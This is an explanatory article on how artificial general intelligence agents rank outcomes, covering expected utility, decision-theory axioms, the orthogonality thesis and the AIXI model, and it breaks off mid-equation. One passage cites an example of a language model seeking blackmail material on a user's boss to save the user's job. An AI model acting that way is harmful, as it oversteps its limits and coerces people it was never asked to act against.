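# How an artificial general intelligence evaluates outcomes to choose actions and experiments

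## Predicting an outcome and preferring it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do many kinds of mental work at least as well as people can, according to Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Much of the research on how AGIs might behave and how people might control them treats an AGI as an agent, meaning a system that repeatedly receives observations and selects actions. This research takes its account of choice from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences together determine what to do. On this account, an agent needs to forecast what each available action would lead to and rank the futures it forecasts. An engineer could replace the forecasting method without changing the ranking method, or the reverse.

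An agent's ranking of outcomes guides which experiments it runs as well as its other actions, because running an experiment is also an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view as being that an agent's beliefs and desires (or values) completely determine its choices, but adds that this view is open to dispute.

### The agent and its laboratory

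Suppose a computer runs a small chemistry laboratory. It controls a hot plate, a cooling bath, an optical scanner and a camera, and a vial on the bench holds a sample. The computer is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The agent selects an action, such as heating the vial, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image of white crystals. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, compares this turn-taking to a game of chess. Time in a real laboratory is continuous, but Hibbard argues that a series of separate steps works as well if the steps are short enough.

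The history is the sequence of all actions and observations up to a given moment. The agent's world model takes a history and a candidate action and assigns a probability to each possible next observation. In Hibbard's version, the model assigns a probability to every possible history, and the agent uses these to calculate its forecasts. To find the probability of crystals after heating, it divides the probability of "this history, then heating, then crystals" by the combined probability of everything that could follow heating at this point. Because the history includes earlier vials, their results can affect the forecast for the present one. If three vials from the same batch have already charred on the hot plate, a model that learns from experience will assign a lower probability to crystals for the fourth.

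A policy specifies which action to take after each history, such as "after this history, heat the vial." Hibbard's policies specify a single action each time, while *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) lets a policy assign a probability to each action.

A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, higher for better. An agent rarely observes the whole state of its environment (the camera shows only the surface of the sample), so Aslanides and colleagues apply the utility function to histories, from which the agent has to infer the state. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also apply it to whole interaction histories. They treat the more familiar design, in which the agent receives a number from outside with each observation and adds the numbers up, as a special case. In the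 laboratory, "crystals" and "ash" can be short for histories that end in those observations.

### Weighing the outcomes

The usual rule for combining forecasts with utilities is expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, h)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *h* is the history so far, and *o* is a possible outcome. The world model gives P(o | a, h), the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action after that history. The utility function gives U(o), how good the outcome would be. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds the products, which gives the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest total.

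Decision theorists disagree about how to read the formula's phrase "if the agent takes that action" when the action is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the dispute with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box with money, or left it empty, according to a forecast of what the chooser will do. This difficulty does not arise in the laboratory, because choosing the hot plate over the bath gives no information about what is in the vial.

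Suppose the world model predicts that heating the vial will produce crystals with probability 0.7 and ash with probability 0.3, and that cooling it will certainly leave a liquid. The utility function assigns 10 to crystals, 5 to liquid and 0 to ash. Heating has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and cooling has 1 × 5 = 5, so the agent heats the vial. If someone then lowers the utility of crystals to 6, perhaps because the laboratory already has enough of them, and changes nothing else, the expected utility of heating falls to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. Cooling stays at 5, so the agent cools the vial.

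| Utility of crystals | Utility of liquid | Utility of ash | Expected utility of heating | Expected utility of cooling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | Heat |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 5 | Cool |

The forecasts are the same in both rows, but the choices are opposite. A chemist checking the world model for mistakes would find the same ones, if any, in both cases, and teaching the two agents more chemistry would not make them agree.

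The order of the outcomes is also the same in both rows: crystals best, liquid next, ash worst. What changed is the spacing. With crystals at 10, liquid sits halfway up the scale from ash to crystals, and with crystals at 6 it sits five-sixths of the way up. Heating amounts to a 0.7 chance of the top of the scale and a 0.3 chance of the bottom, so it beats cooling only while liquid sits less than 0.7 of the way up. (With liquid at 5 and ash at 0, the switch comes when crystals are worth about 7.14.)

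The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility under one set of utilities, by 5 to 4, but leaving it at home wins by 4.4 to 4 under another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order. So when outcomes are uncertain, a list from best to worst is not always enough, and the agent also needs to account for how much better one outcome is than another. The absolute size of the utilities carries no information, though. Doubling every utility in the first row of the table and adding 1 still leaves heating ahead, by 15 to 11.

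The numbers measure the agent's preferences, which is how contemporary decision theorists typically use "utility". Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, which these numbers do not measure. A utility of 10 for crystals means that the agent's choices favour crystals to that degree. In what follows, saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its choices favour it.

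Hibbard applies the method to a more complicated case, in which a police robot sees a hitman aim at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard assigns them values from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt), with the victim's fate counting for more than the hitman's. Given his probabilities for what a shot would do, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. If the two men's places in the table of values are swapped and the probabilities stay the same, holding fire has an expected value of 0.84 and shooting about 0.34, so the robot holds fire.

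A single choice does not reveal how much an agent's forecast and its preference each contributed to it. Someone who watches the laboratory agent heat a vial, and who knows its decision rule but none of the numbers, cannot tell whether the agent values crystals highly or merely thinks they are likely. An agent that assigns crystals a value of only 6 will also heat the vial once its probability of crystals passes five-sixths.

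### Experiments are actions too

The rule applies equally to practical and investigative actions. Passing the vial under the optical scanner takes time and electricity, and the world model can forecast its possible results. Heating a spare drop of the sample just to see what happens is also an action. An agent therefore faces the same problem in choosing what to investigate as in choosing what to make. Its world model might predict how much each test would reveal, but the agent would still need a way to decide whether the answer is worth having.

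An agent might run a test because the result helps it reach some other goal. Suppose the agent that assigns crystals a utility of 10 can use the scanner to see in advance whether a vial will crystallise or char. It could then heat the vials that will crystallise and cool the rest to avoid making ash. The scanner reading has no utility of its own. If the agent would take the same next step whatever the reading, the scan doesn't help, and any time or resources it uses are a reason to skip it.

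Another agent might run a test because it wants the answer. Suppose the vial holds one of two compounds. One always crystallises on the hot plate, the other always chars, and both stay liquid in the bath. The 0.7 and the 0.3 are the agent's probabilities for which compound it has. Suppose also that its utility function scores each outcome by how much uncertainty it removes, measured in bits. Heating identifies the compound, so it scores about 0.88 bits whether the result is crystals or ash. Cooling scores zero because both compounds stay liquid. The agent therefore heats the vial and has no preference between crystals and ash.

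If crystals have a utility of 10 and no scanner is available, the agent that wants knowledge and the agent that wants crystals do the same thing with the first vial, so an observer who saw only that vial could not tell them apart. If crystals appear, the crystal-seeking agent will heat every further vial of the same compound, while the knowledge-seeking agent will turn to something else because it has nothing left to learn from heating that compound.

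Agents with different utility functions can use the same expected utility rule, and researchers rely on this when they build knowledge-seeking agents. Aslanides and colleagues note that their knowledge-seeking agents differ in implementation from the corresponding reward-maximising agent only in their utility functions. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) sets up an internal exploration problem with the same states and actions as the external task, but replaces the external reward with expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017) uses the term "utility agent" for a learner whose built-in utility function replaces reward, and counts knowledge-seeking agents as one kind.

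The distinction long predates these systems. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applies its measure to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Psychologists similarly distinguish extrinsically motivated behaviour, which aims at an external reward such as a prize or a high grade, from intrinsically motivated behaviour, which people engage in for its own sake. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether an analogous distinction is meaningful for machine learning systems. It clearly is in the narrow sense of the vial example, since the two utility functions differ and lead to different behaviour from the second vial on. The formula doesn't show whether a machine's interest in an answer resembles human curiosity in any richer sense.

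### Several names for the ranking, and a separate question

Researchers in different fields have worked on this problem under different names. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback, the usual term is "reward", meaning a number the agent receives from outside as part of its observations. Wyeth and Hutter quote the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a signal. Decision theorists speak of utility functions. Hibbard treats reward as one form of utility function, whose values the environment supplies. An agent that maximises reward therefore depends on whatever sends the signal, unlike an agent with a built-in utility function.

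Roboticists also use the terms "needs", "motivations" and "value systems". *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) discusses all three within a single framework based on utility. Merrick (2010) used "value system" for whatever motivates a robot to explore and learn, and compared four value systems on a Lego Mindstorms robot, with motivations that included seeking novelty and seeking competence. "Value system" is the broadest of these terms, because it covers whatever in an agent ranks outcomes as better or worse, whether that is one function or many separate mechanisms.

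The word "value" also raises the separate question of which values a machine ought to have. Everitt and colleagues list "value specification", the problem of getting an AGI to work towards the right goals, among the open problems of AGI safety. The expected utility rule doesn't help with this problem. It gives the best action for an agent that values crystals at 10 or for one that values them at 6, but provides no way to tell whether either number is a mistake.

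Better forecasting may not give an AGI better goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Everitt and colleagues review, essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. They relate it to David Hume's argument that reason is the slave of passion and that no one can derive a passion by reasoning. The thesis doesn't specify which goals the builders of an AGI will actually give it. Everitt and colleagues conclude from it that designers who want an AGI to pursue goals they approve of will have to design it to do so, because such goals will not emerge on their own as the system gets smarter.

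## Why an intelligent system needs some way to rank outcomes

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that forecasts alone cannot settle a choice, and Everitt and colleagues connect his view of reason with the orthogonality thesis. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that people often cite for the stronger claim that a rational agent must have a utility function. A more recent argument starts from the number of futures a computer would have to examine. These arguments prove different things, and the theorem proves less than people sometimes suppose.

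### Hume on reason and motive

Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will* distinguishes abstract reasoning, such as mathematics, from reasoning about causes and effects. Abstract reasoning affects what people do only by informing their causal reasoning. For example, a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another gives him a motive to act only if he cares about the cause or the effect.

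The expected utility rule has the same property. Suppose the laboratory computer's utility function gives crystals, liquid and ash the same number, *c*. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to 1, so for every action *a*:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, h)\, c = c$$

Heating and cooling both score *c*, and a perfect world model would not change that, because the scores do not depend on its forecasts.

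Hume also claims that reason cannot oppose a preference. He calls any state that moves people to act a "passion", and argues that no fact can contradict a passion because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent how things are. He allows that a passion can rest on a mistaken belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste good will stop longing for it when they learn that it tastes bad. But this corrects only their belief about the fruit, and they still like good flavours as much as before.

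Hume's argument about passions can apply to a computer because it requires only something that favours some outcomes over others, whether or not this involves feeling. Hume's passions include calm desires that produce little emotion, which people know mainly by their effects and often mistake for reason. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, makes the stronger claim that goal-seeking in all agents rests on desire and feeling.

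An agent that wants only knowledge also needs some way to rank outcomes. In a later restatement, Hume writes that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion give no motive "whether known or unknown". A knowledge-seeking agent is not indifferent to whether it knows a fact, because it prefers to know more.

Philosophers still dispute the theory of motivation that grew out of this argument. Holton's *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* distinguishes between the claim that beliefs are not enough to motivate an agent and the later claim that desires are necessary. It contrasts both with Kant's view that judging an action to be right can be enough to motivate it. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes the usual distinction between the two states, which is that a belief functions to fit the mind to the world and a desire functions to fit the world to the mind.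 Some philosophers think a single state, called a "besire", can do both.

Humeans hold that even the belief that something will be pleasant moves only people who want the pleasure (Pogge 2007). *Moral Motivation* describes a harder case, in which someone wants to do something but refrains because they judge it unjust. A Humean could reply that this person also wants to be just. *Moral Motivation* objects that if "desire" covers every judgement of that sort, the Humean theory becomes true by definition.

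This disagreement matters little to someone designing a machine, because a system that refrains from an act because it judges the outcome unjust has ranked that outcome below the alternative. Hume's argument applies only to systems whose actions depend on their forecasts. A timer that switches on the hot plate every morning doesn't rank outcomes, and it would heat a vial of explosive as readily as a vial of salt. The argument also doesn't specify what form the ranking takes. Hume thinks people have many conflicting passions, and that which one prevails depends on the person's character or present mood.

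### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences and derived the numbers. The preferences are between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem requires the preferences to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
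- Transitivity: an agent that prefers crystals to liquid, and liquid to ash, also prefers crystals to ash. The same goes for indifference.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which one the agent prefers. An agent that prefers crystals to liquid also prefers a coin toss between crystals and ash to a coin toss between liquid and ash.
- Continuity: if liquid ranks between crystals and ash, then a gamble with a high enough chance of crystals (and otherwise ash) beats certain liquid, and a gamble with a low enough chance of crystals loses to it. Neither chance has to be 1 or 0.

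If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected value of *u*.

To construct *u*, a mathematician gives ash a utility of 0 and crystals a utility of 1, then finds the gamble between them that the agent considers exactly as good as getting liquid for certain. The chance of crystals in that gamble is the utility of liquid. It is 0.5 for the agent that valued crystals at 10 and five-sixths for the agent that valued them at 6, which are the same utilities as before with the scale shrunk to run from 0 to 1. Independence then allows the mathematician to replace every outcome in a complicated prospect with its matching gamble, until only a single overall chance of crystals rather than ash remains. The agent prefers the prospect with the higher chance of crystals.

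The theorem takes the probabilities as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as objective chances, like the odds of a fair lottery, so their result does not explain where an agent's forecasts come from. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but requires additional axioms.

The best-known argument that an agent's preferences should satisfy the transitivity axiom is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* builds one from a coffee drinker's preferences. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when two cups taste the same she prefers the one with less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes three better.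 So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

A buyer who prefers three lumps of sugar to one, two to three, and one to two has no consistent ranking of the options. If she starts with a one-lump cup, she will swap it for a three-lump cup, swap that for a two-lump cup, and then pay a penny to swap back to one lump. She then has the cup she started with and a penny less, and the seller can repeat the trades.

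This works only on someone who considers each offer on its own. A drinker who knows about all three offers can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and a penny less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps three lumps without paying anything.

But the seller can rearrange the offers so that foresight no longer protects her. She again starts with one lump. The seller first offers to let her pay a penny to keep it, then to swap it for two lumps, and finally to swap it for three. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer. At the last offer, she would take three lumps over one. She foresees this, so the second offer is in effect a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. The first offer is therefore a choice between one lump minus a penny and two lumps. She pays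 as long as her preference for one lump over two is worth more than a penny to her, even though she could have kept the same cup for free by refusing every offer.

Paying was arguably sensible, since she could not make her later self refuse. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this but faults her circular preferences, which put the free option out of her reach. An agent can also violate transitivity without having circular preferences, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but being indifferent between A and C. Adding a small bonus to C will usually make the agent prefer it to A, which completes the circle.

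A machine could lose out in this way even without a seller to exploit it. Suppose the laboratory computer preferred crystals to a solution, a solution to a gel, and a gel to crystals, and looked only one step ahead. It would keep converting the sample from one form to the next indefinitely, using electricity each time. This gives its builders a good reason to remove the circular preferences, but it does not prove that every intelligent system lacks them, since a machine that never encounters such a wasteful sequence loses nothing.

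Support for the other axioms is uneven. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness and independence with further money pumps, but for continuity it offers only an argument that is close to a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four major challenges to the claim that expected utility describes all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods with no common scale of measurement, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A laboratory computer would violate continuity if it refused to accept any chance of a fire in exchange for crystals, but its owners might not want to correct it.

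### What the theorem leaves open

Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, it may not contain a utility function or calculate with one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it a human teller.

In Meacham and Weisberg's other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow on the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they treat as dispositions to behave, stay the same. He now attaches a high utility to putting Irene Adler in danger, but he still chooses whatever keeps her safe. Applying the theorem to his preferences would give his old utilities, which no longer describe his mind. A critic may doubt that such a state is psychologically possible. Meacham and Weisberg reply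 that ruling it out takes an assumption about how minds work, which the theorem does not supply. They think the evidence about people is against that assumption. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

A machine's choices can fit a utility function even if the machine never computes one. An engineer could in principle store a table listing the machine's choice between every pair of prospects. If the entries satisfied the axioms of expected utility, a utility function would describe the machine's choices exactly, even though the machine only looked them up in the table. A reader commenting on *On expected utility part 1* argues that the framework fits even a rock, because a rock never acts against a preference for sitting still.

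The essay *On expected utility* concludes that an agent that meets the conditions acts like an expected utility maximiser. Both the conditions and the expected utility rule leave open which outcomes are worth pursuing.

### Too many futures to examine

The computational argument concerns the stage before an agent has any final outcomes to compare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) begins with chess. With about 30 possible moves a turn over about 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible games, or roughly 4 × 10^88. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 10^63 years. The number of possible written answers is even larger. A language model composing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers. Even the laboratory computer, with only a hot plate, a bath, a scanner and a camera, has about a trillion possible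 twenty-step plans, not counting variations in temperature and timing.

Heylighen calls this explosion of possibilities the frame problem. The term originally referred to the narrower problem, in logic-based AI, of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Many writers now use it, as he does, for the general difficulty of finding what is relevant without first considering everything.

People handle this difficulty with rules of thumb, but most of these work for only one kind of problem. Heylighen thinks the only widely applicable one is hill-climbing, in which a person estimates how promising each immediate next step is, takes the best one, and backs up after a dead end. This requires more than a ranking of final results. A player at move 12 who can't follow each line of play to its end needs to judge whether a position is getting better or worse, and a rule that scores only finished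 games can't help with that. Hume's argument implied that an agent must care about something its actions lead to. When there are too many paths to follow to the end, the agent also needs a way to compare the steps along the way.

According to Heylighen, living things rank outcomes using what Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called vicarious selectors, which act as substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that could have killed it. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. Evolution later added more abstract selectors, so an animal that sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and avoid the bush. Human selectors also include learned associations and social norms. Selectors sometimes fail, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous, but evolution removes animals that make such mistakes systematically.

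These mechanisms work partly independently, on different aspects of a situation and over different stretches of time. Heylighen stresses that the organism never adds their evaluations into a single number. Whichever mechanism fits the moment can take over. An animal approaching food may have overcome its fear, but when a twig cracks, the fear takes over and the animal flees.

He also argues that a single utility function cannot capture such a system, and that its inconsistency is useful because it keeps the organism adaptable. One of his examples is a person who eats freely when hungry but, when less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. This isn't inconsistent in the theorem's sense, because eating when hungry and eating when nearly full are different outcomes, and one utility function over histories could rank the first high and the second low. There has to be a limit on which differences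 count, since any behaviour looks consistent if every difference in circumstances does. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts only differences that a rational agent may care about, and hunger is surely one of them.

Heylighen's biological evidence therefore gives good support to the idea that animals manage without adding everything up. A utility function could still describe what they do, as long as their choices aren't circular and don't break the other axioms.

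### Whether knowledge brings values with it

Heylighen uses both the selectors and the frame problem to argue against the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies the thesis to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

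Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent with a strong enough standing desire to count sand might still count sand, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side and says only that the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom's claim is about what is logically possible, and he notes that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be difficult in practice.

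Heylighen disagrees, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in organisms. Vision picks out dangers and useful objects and largely ignores the rest, and a foul taste is both a dislike and a prediction of illness. Five years earlier, Bruiger had made the related argument that intelligence independent of goals is a human ideal which no organism achieves. Heylighen extends the point to language models, which learn to predict text written by people. He assumes that most authors keep to ordinary moral norms, so a model absorbs those norms along with the facts. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong", and practically never with "a type of motor sport". If a user asked for a system to maximise paperclip production, Heylighen thinks there is no chance that the model would propose human bodies as raw material.

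This is a plausible account of why language models have recognisably human values by default, but it is weaker as an objection to Bostrom. Language models learn facts and norms from the same text, but that does not rule out building another kind of system with the same facts and different norms. Human writing also includes crime novels, propaganda and the memoirs of tyrants, and a good predictor of text must be able to continue those too.

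Some of Heylighen's own remarks also weaken his argument. He accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. He also says language models have the advantage that developers can easily retrain one that makes systematic moral mistakes. If retraining can correct a model's values and leave most of its knowledge intact, then values and knowledge are at least partly separable. Researchers can measure how separable they are and how stable a model's learned preferences are.

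Heylighen's other objection would apply to any AI. He argues that an agent that judged every step purely by its effect on one fixed goal would face the frame problem again, because it would have to trace each effect through every possible sequence of events. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, tree roots, software bugs and endless other threats, as well as how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would introduce the problem of rust. He concludes that no amount of intelligence could complete the task.

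Chess programs are a counterexample to the general form of this argument. A chess program has one goal, which the rules fix, and it searches some way ahead and applies an approximate evaluation to the positions it reaches, rather than examining 10^88 sequences. At 30 moves a turn, there are only 810,000 sequences of four moves, which a computer can examine easily, and a good program skips most of them. In modern programs, a neural network supplies the evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

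When such a program scores a position, it judges how promising the position is, which is the kind of judgement hill-climbing requires. The score estimates how likely the position is to lead to a win, so it is a forecast rather than a further value that competes with winning, and the single goal still determines what counts as promising. The program only needs a better move than its opponent finds, not the best possible one. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would not have to eliminate every obstacle, because it could deal with the most likely ones and carry on, as factory managers do.

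Chess is unusually well suited to learning an evaluation, though. The board is fully visible, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games, each with a definite result. Heylighen grants that computing power helps a great deal with such well-structured problems. His doubts concern open-ended problems, where reliable data are scarce. An agent cannot rerun an economy millions of times to learn which early actions lead to more paperclips. The chess example shows that pursuing a single goal does not require exhaustive search, but it leaves open whether an agent with a single goal could learn a good enough evaluation outside the game.

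The reply also doesn't show that an agent needs a single goal. Engineers could build the laboratory computer from separate mechanisms: one that stops the heating at any forecast of smoke, one that favours colours the camera has not recorded before, and one that saves electricity. No part of the machine would add up a score. But when heating a vial would probably produce both smoke and a new colour, something has to determine which mechanism prevails. Even a crude rule that avoiding smoke always comes first ranks a safe vial above an interesting one. A machine that chooses by its forecasts needs some ranking of this kind. The engineers could also write the ranking as one table of utilities, but nothing in Hume's argument, the theorem or the arithmetic of search shows that they have to.

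## How a reward-maximising agent turns predictions into actions

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that receives a reward with each observation and picks the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish the calculation. Researchers study it because it specifies every step from forecast to action for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment.

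*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with the easier case of an agent that knows the true probabilities of everything its environment might do. Such an agent can find the best action by calculation alone. AIXI does the same calculation with a weighted mixture of guesses in place of the true probabilities.

### A mixture of programs

AIXI's guesses about how the environment works are computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs an observation and a reward after every action. AIXI considers all such programs. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^-ℓ, so making a program 10 bits longer cuts its starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, the preference for simple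 explanations.

The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Aslanides and colleagues write the rule for hypotheses that give probabilities:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \, \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here *ν* is a hypothesis, *w* is its weight, *e* is the observation and reward the agent has just received, and *ξ* is the whole mixture. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the result a higher probability than the mixture did. Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 0.5 and give crystals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture gives crystals a probability of 0.5. If crystals appear, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. Hutter's programs make definite predictions, so the agent simply drops every program whose output differs from what happened, and the rest keep their relative weights.

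If some program can generate the true probabilities, the mixture's forecasts of observations and rewards converge on them for the actions the agent actually takes. The agent learns from earlier vials that a camera image of white crystals tends to arrive with a high reward, just as it learns any other fact about its environment. The only preference Hutter builds into AIXI is for a larger total reward.

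### Looking ahead two vials

Suppose the laboratory computer has two vials from the same batch, and only two programs still fit its history. One program predicts that heating either vial produces crystals. The other, which is one bit shorter and so has twice the weight, predicts ash. Heating therefore has a 1/3 probability of producing crystals and a 2/3 probability of producing ash. Both programs predict that cooling leaves a liquid. The reward is 15 for crystals, 6 for liquid and 0 for ash.

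The agent works backwards from the second vial. If it heated the first vial and saw crystals, only the crystal program is left, so heating the second is worth 15 and cooling it is worth 6, and the agent would heat it. If it saw ash, heating the second is worth 0 and cooling it is still worth 6, so it would cool it. If it cooled the first vial, it has learned nothing about heat, so heating the second is worth 1/3 × 15 = 5, and it would cool again for 6.

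The agent can now calculate the value of each possible first action. Heating gives a 1/3 chance of 15 + 15 and a 2/3 chance of 0 + 6, which averages 14. Cooling gives 6 + 6 = 12, so the agent heats the first vial. An agent that counted only the next reward would cool it, because cooling gives 6 and heating averages 5.

| Plan for the two vials | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Heat both | 10 |
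| Heat one and cool the other, in either order | 11 |
| Cool both | 12 |
| Heat the first, then heat the second only if the first crystallised | 14 |

No fixed sequence of actions is worth more than 12. The extra 2 comes from letting the second action depend on the first result, which is why the calculation has to alternate between taking the best action and averaging over what the agent might see next. Computer scientists call this alternation expectimax. Heating the first vial here works partly as an experiment. (This incentive to explore is sometimes too weak, which matters for how agents with goals choose experiments.)

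### The formula

AIXI makes the same calculation over every program and every step up to some final one:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- *k* is the current step and *m* is the last step the agent counts. In the example, *k* is the first vial and *m* is the second.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward at the step in the subscript. Everything before step *k* has already happened and is fixed.
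- Each "max" picks the best action at a future step, and each Σ over *o* and *r* adds up the possible results of that action. The dots stand for the same pair repeated at every step in between.
- "arg max" returns the action that achieves the highest total, where "max" would return the total itself.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now to step *m*.
- *q* is a program. The last Σ covers every program that would output exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions.
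- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^-ℓ(*q*) is its starting weight.

The condition under the last Σ already excludes any program that fails to reproduce the past, so Bayes' rule does not appear separately. The formula also skips the division that would turn the remaining weights into probabilities. Hutter points out that this division would scale every action's score by the same factor and so leave the choice unchanged. The agent takes only the first action of its best plan, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

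The choice of the cut-off *m* also affects behaviour. Given the same forecasts and rewards, the laboratory agent cools if *m* is set at the first vial and heats if *m* is set at the second. Many later versions replace the cut-off with discounting, in which rewards count for less the later they arrive, but whoever sets up the agent still decides how much future rewards count.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and showed that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, undercut this argument by proving that every policy has the same property when the environments are all the computable ones, even a policy of always cooling the vial. Leike also showed that an unlucky choice of starting weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The weights depend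 on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language can be long in another.

Hutter gives an example in which no agent could be sure of doing well. The agent's first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the agent must choose it with no evidence about which action leads to which reward. Its forecasts converge too late to help, because no later action can change the rewards.

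Computation is a separate obstacle. Hutter describes a cut-down version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for a limited time *t*, so its computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is around 10^301. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force methods of this kind need very rapidly increasing computing power to make steady gains in intelligence. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that directly predicts the total reward over the next several steps. This agent still needs a reward to predict, but it shows that maximising reward does not strictly require simulating each future step.

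### Which goals a sum of rewards can represent

AIXI is only as general as the reward hypothesis, Sutton's claim that people can think of any goal as maximising expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the claim to hold. The paper treats a goal as preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories.

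If those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function over histories exists. It can be converted into rewards by making the reward for each step the utility of the history after that step minus the utility before it. This reward may depend on the entire history. For example, a chemist who wants exactly ten vials of crystals would have to reward the tenth vial but not the eleventh, which requires counting the vials already made.

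Engineers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step, which the field calls a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that one exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. It amounts to this equation:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

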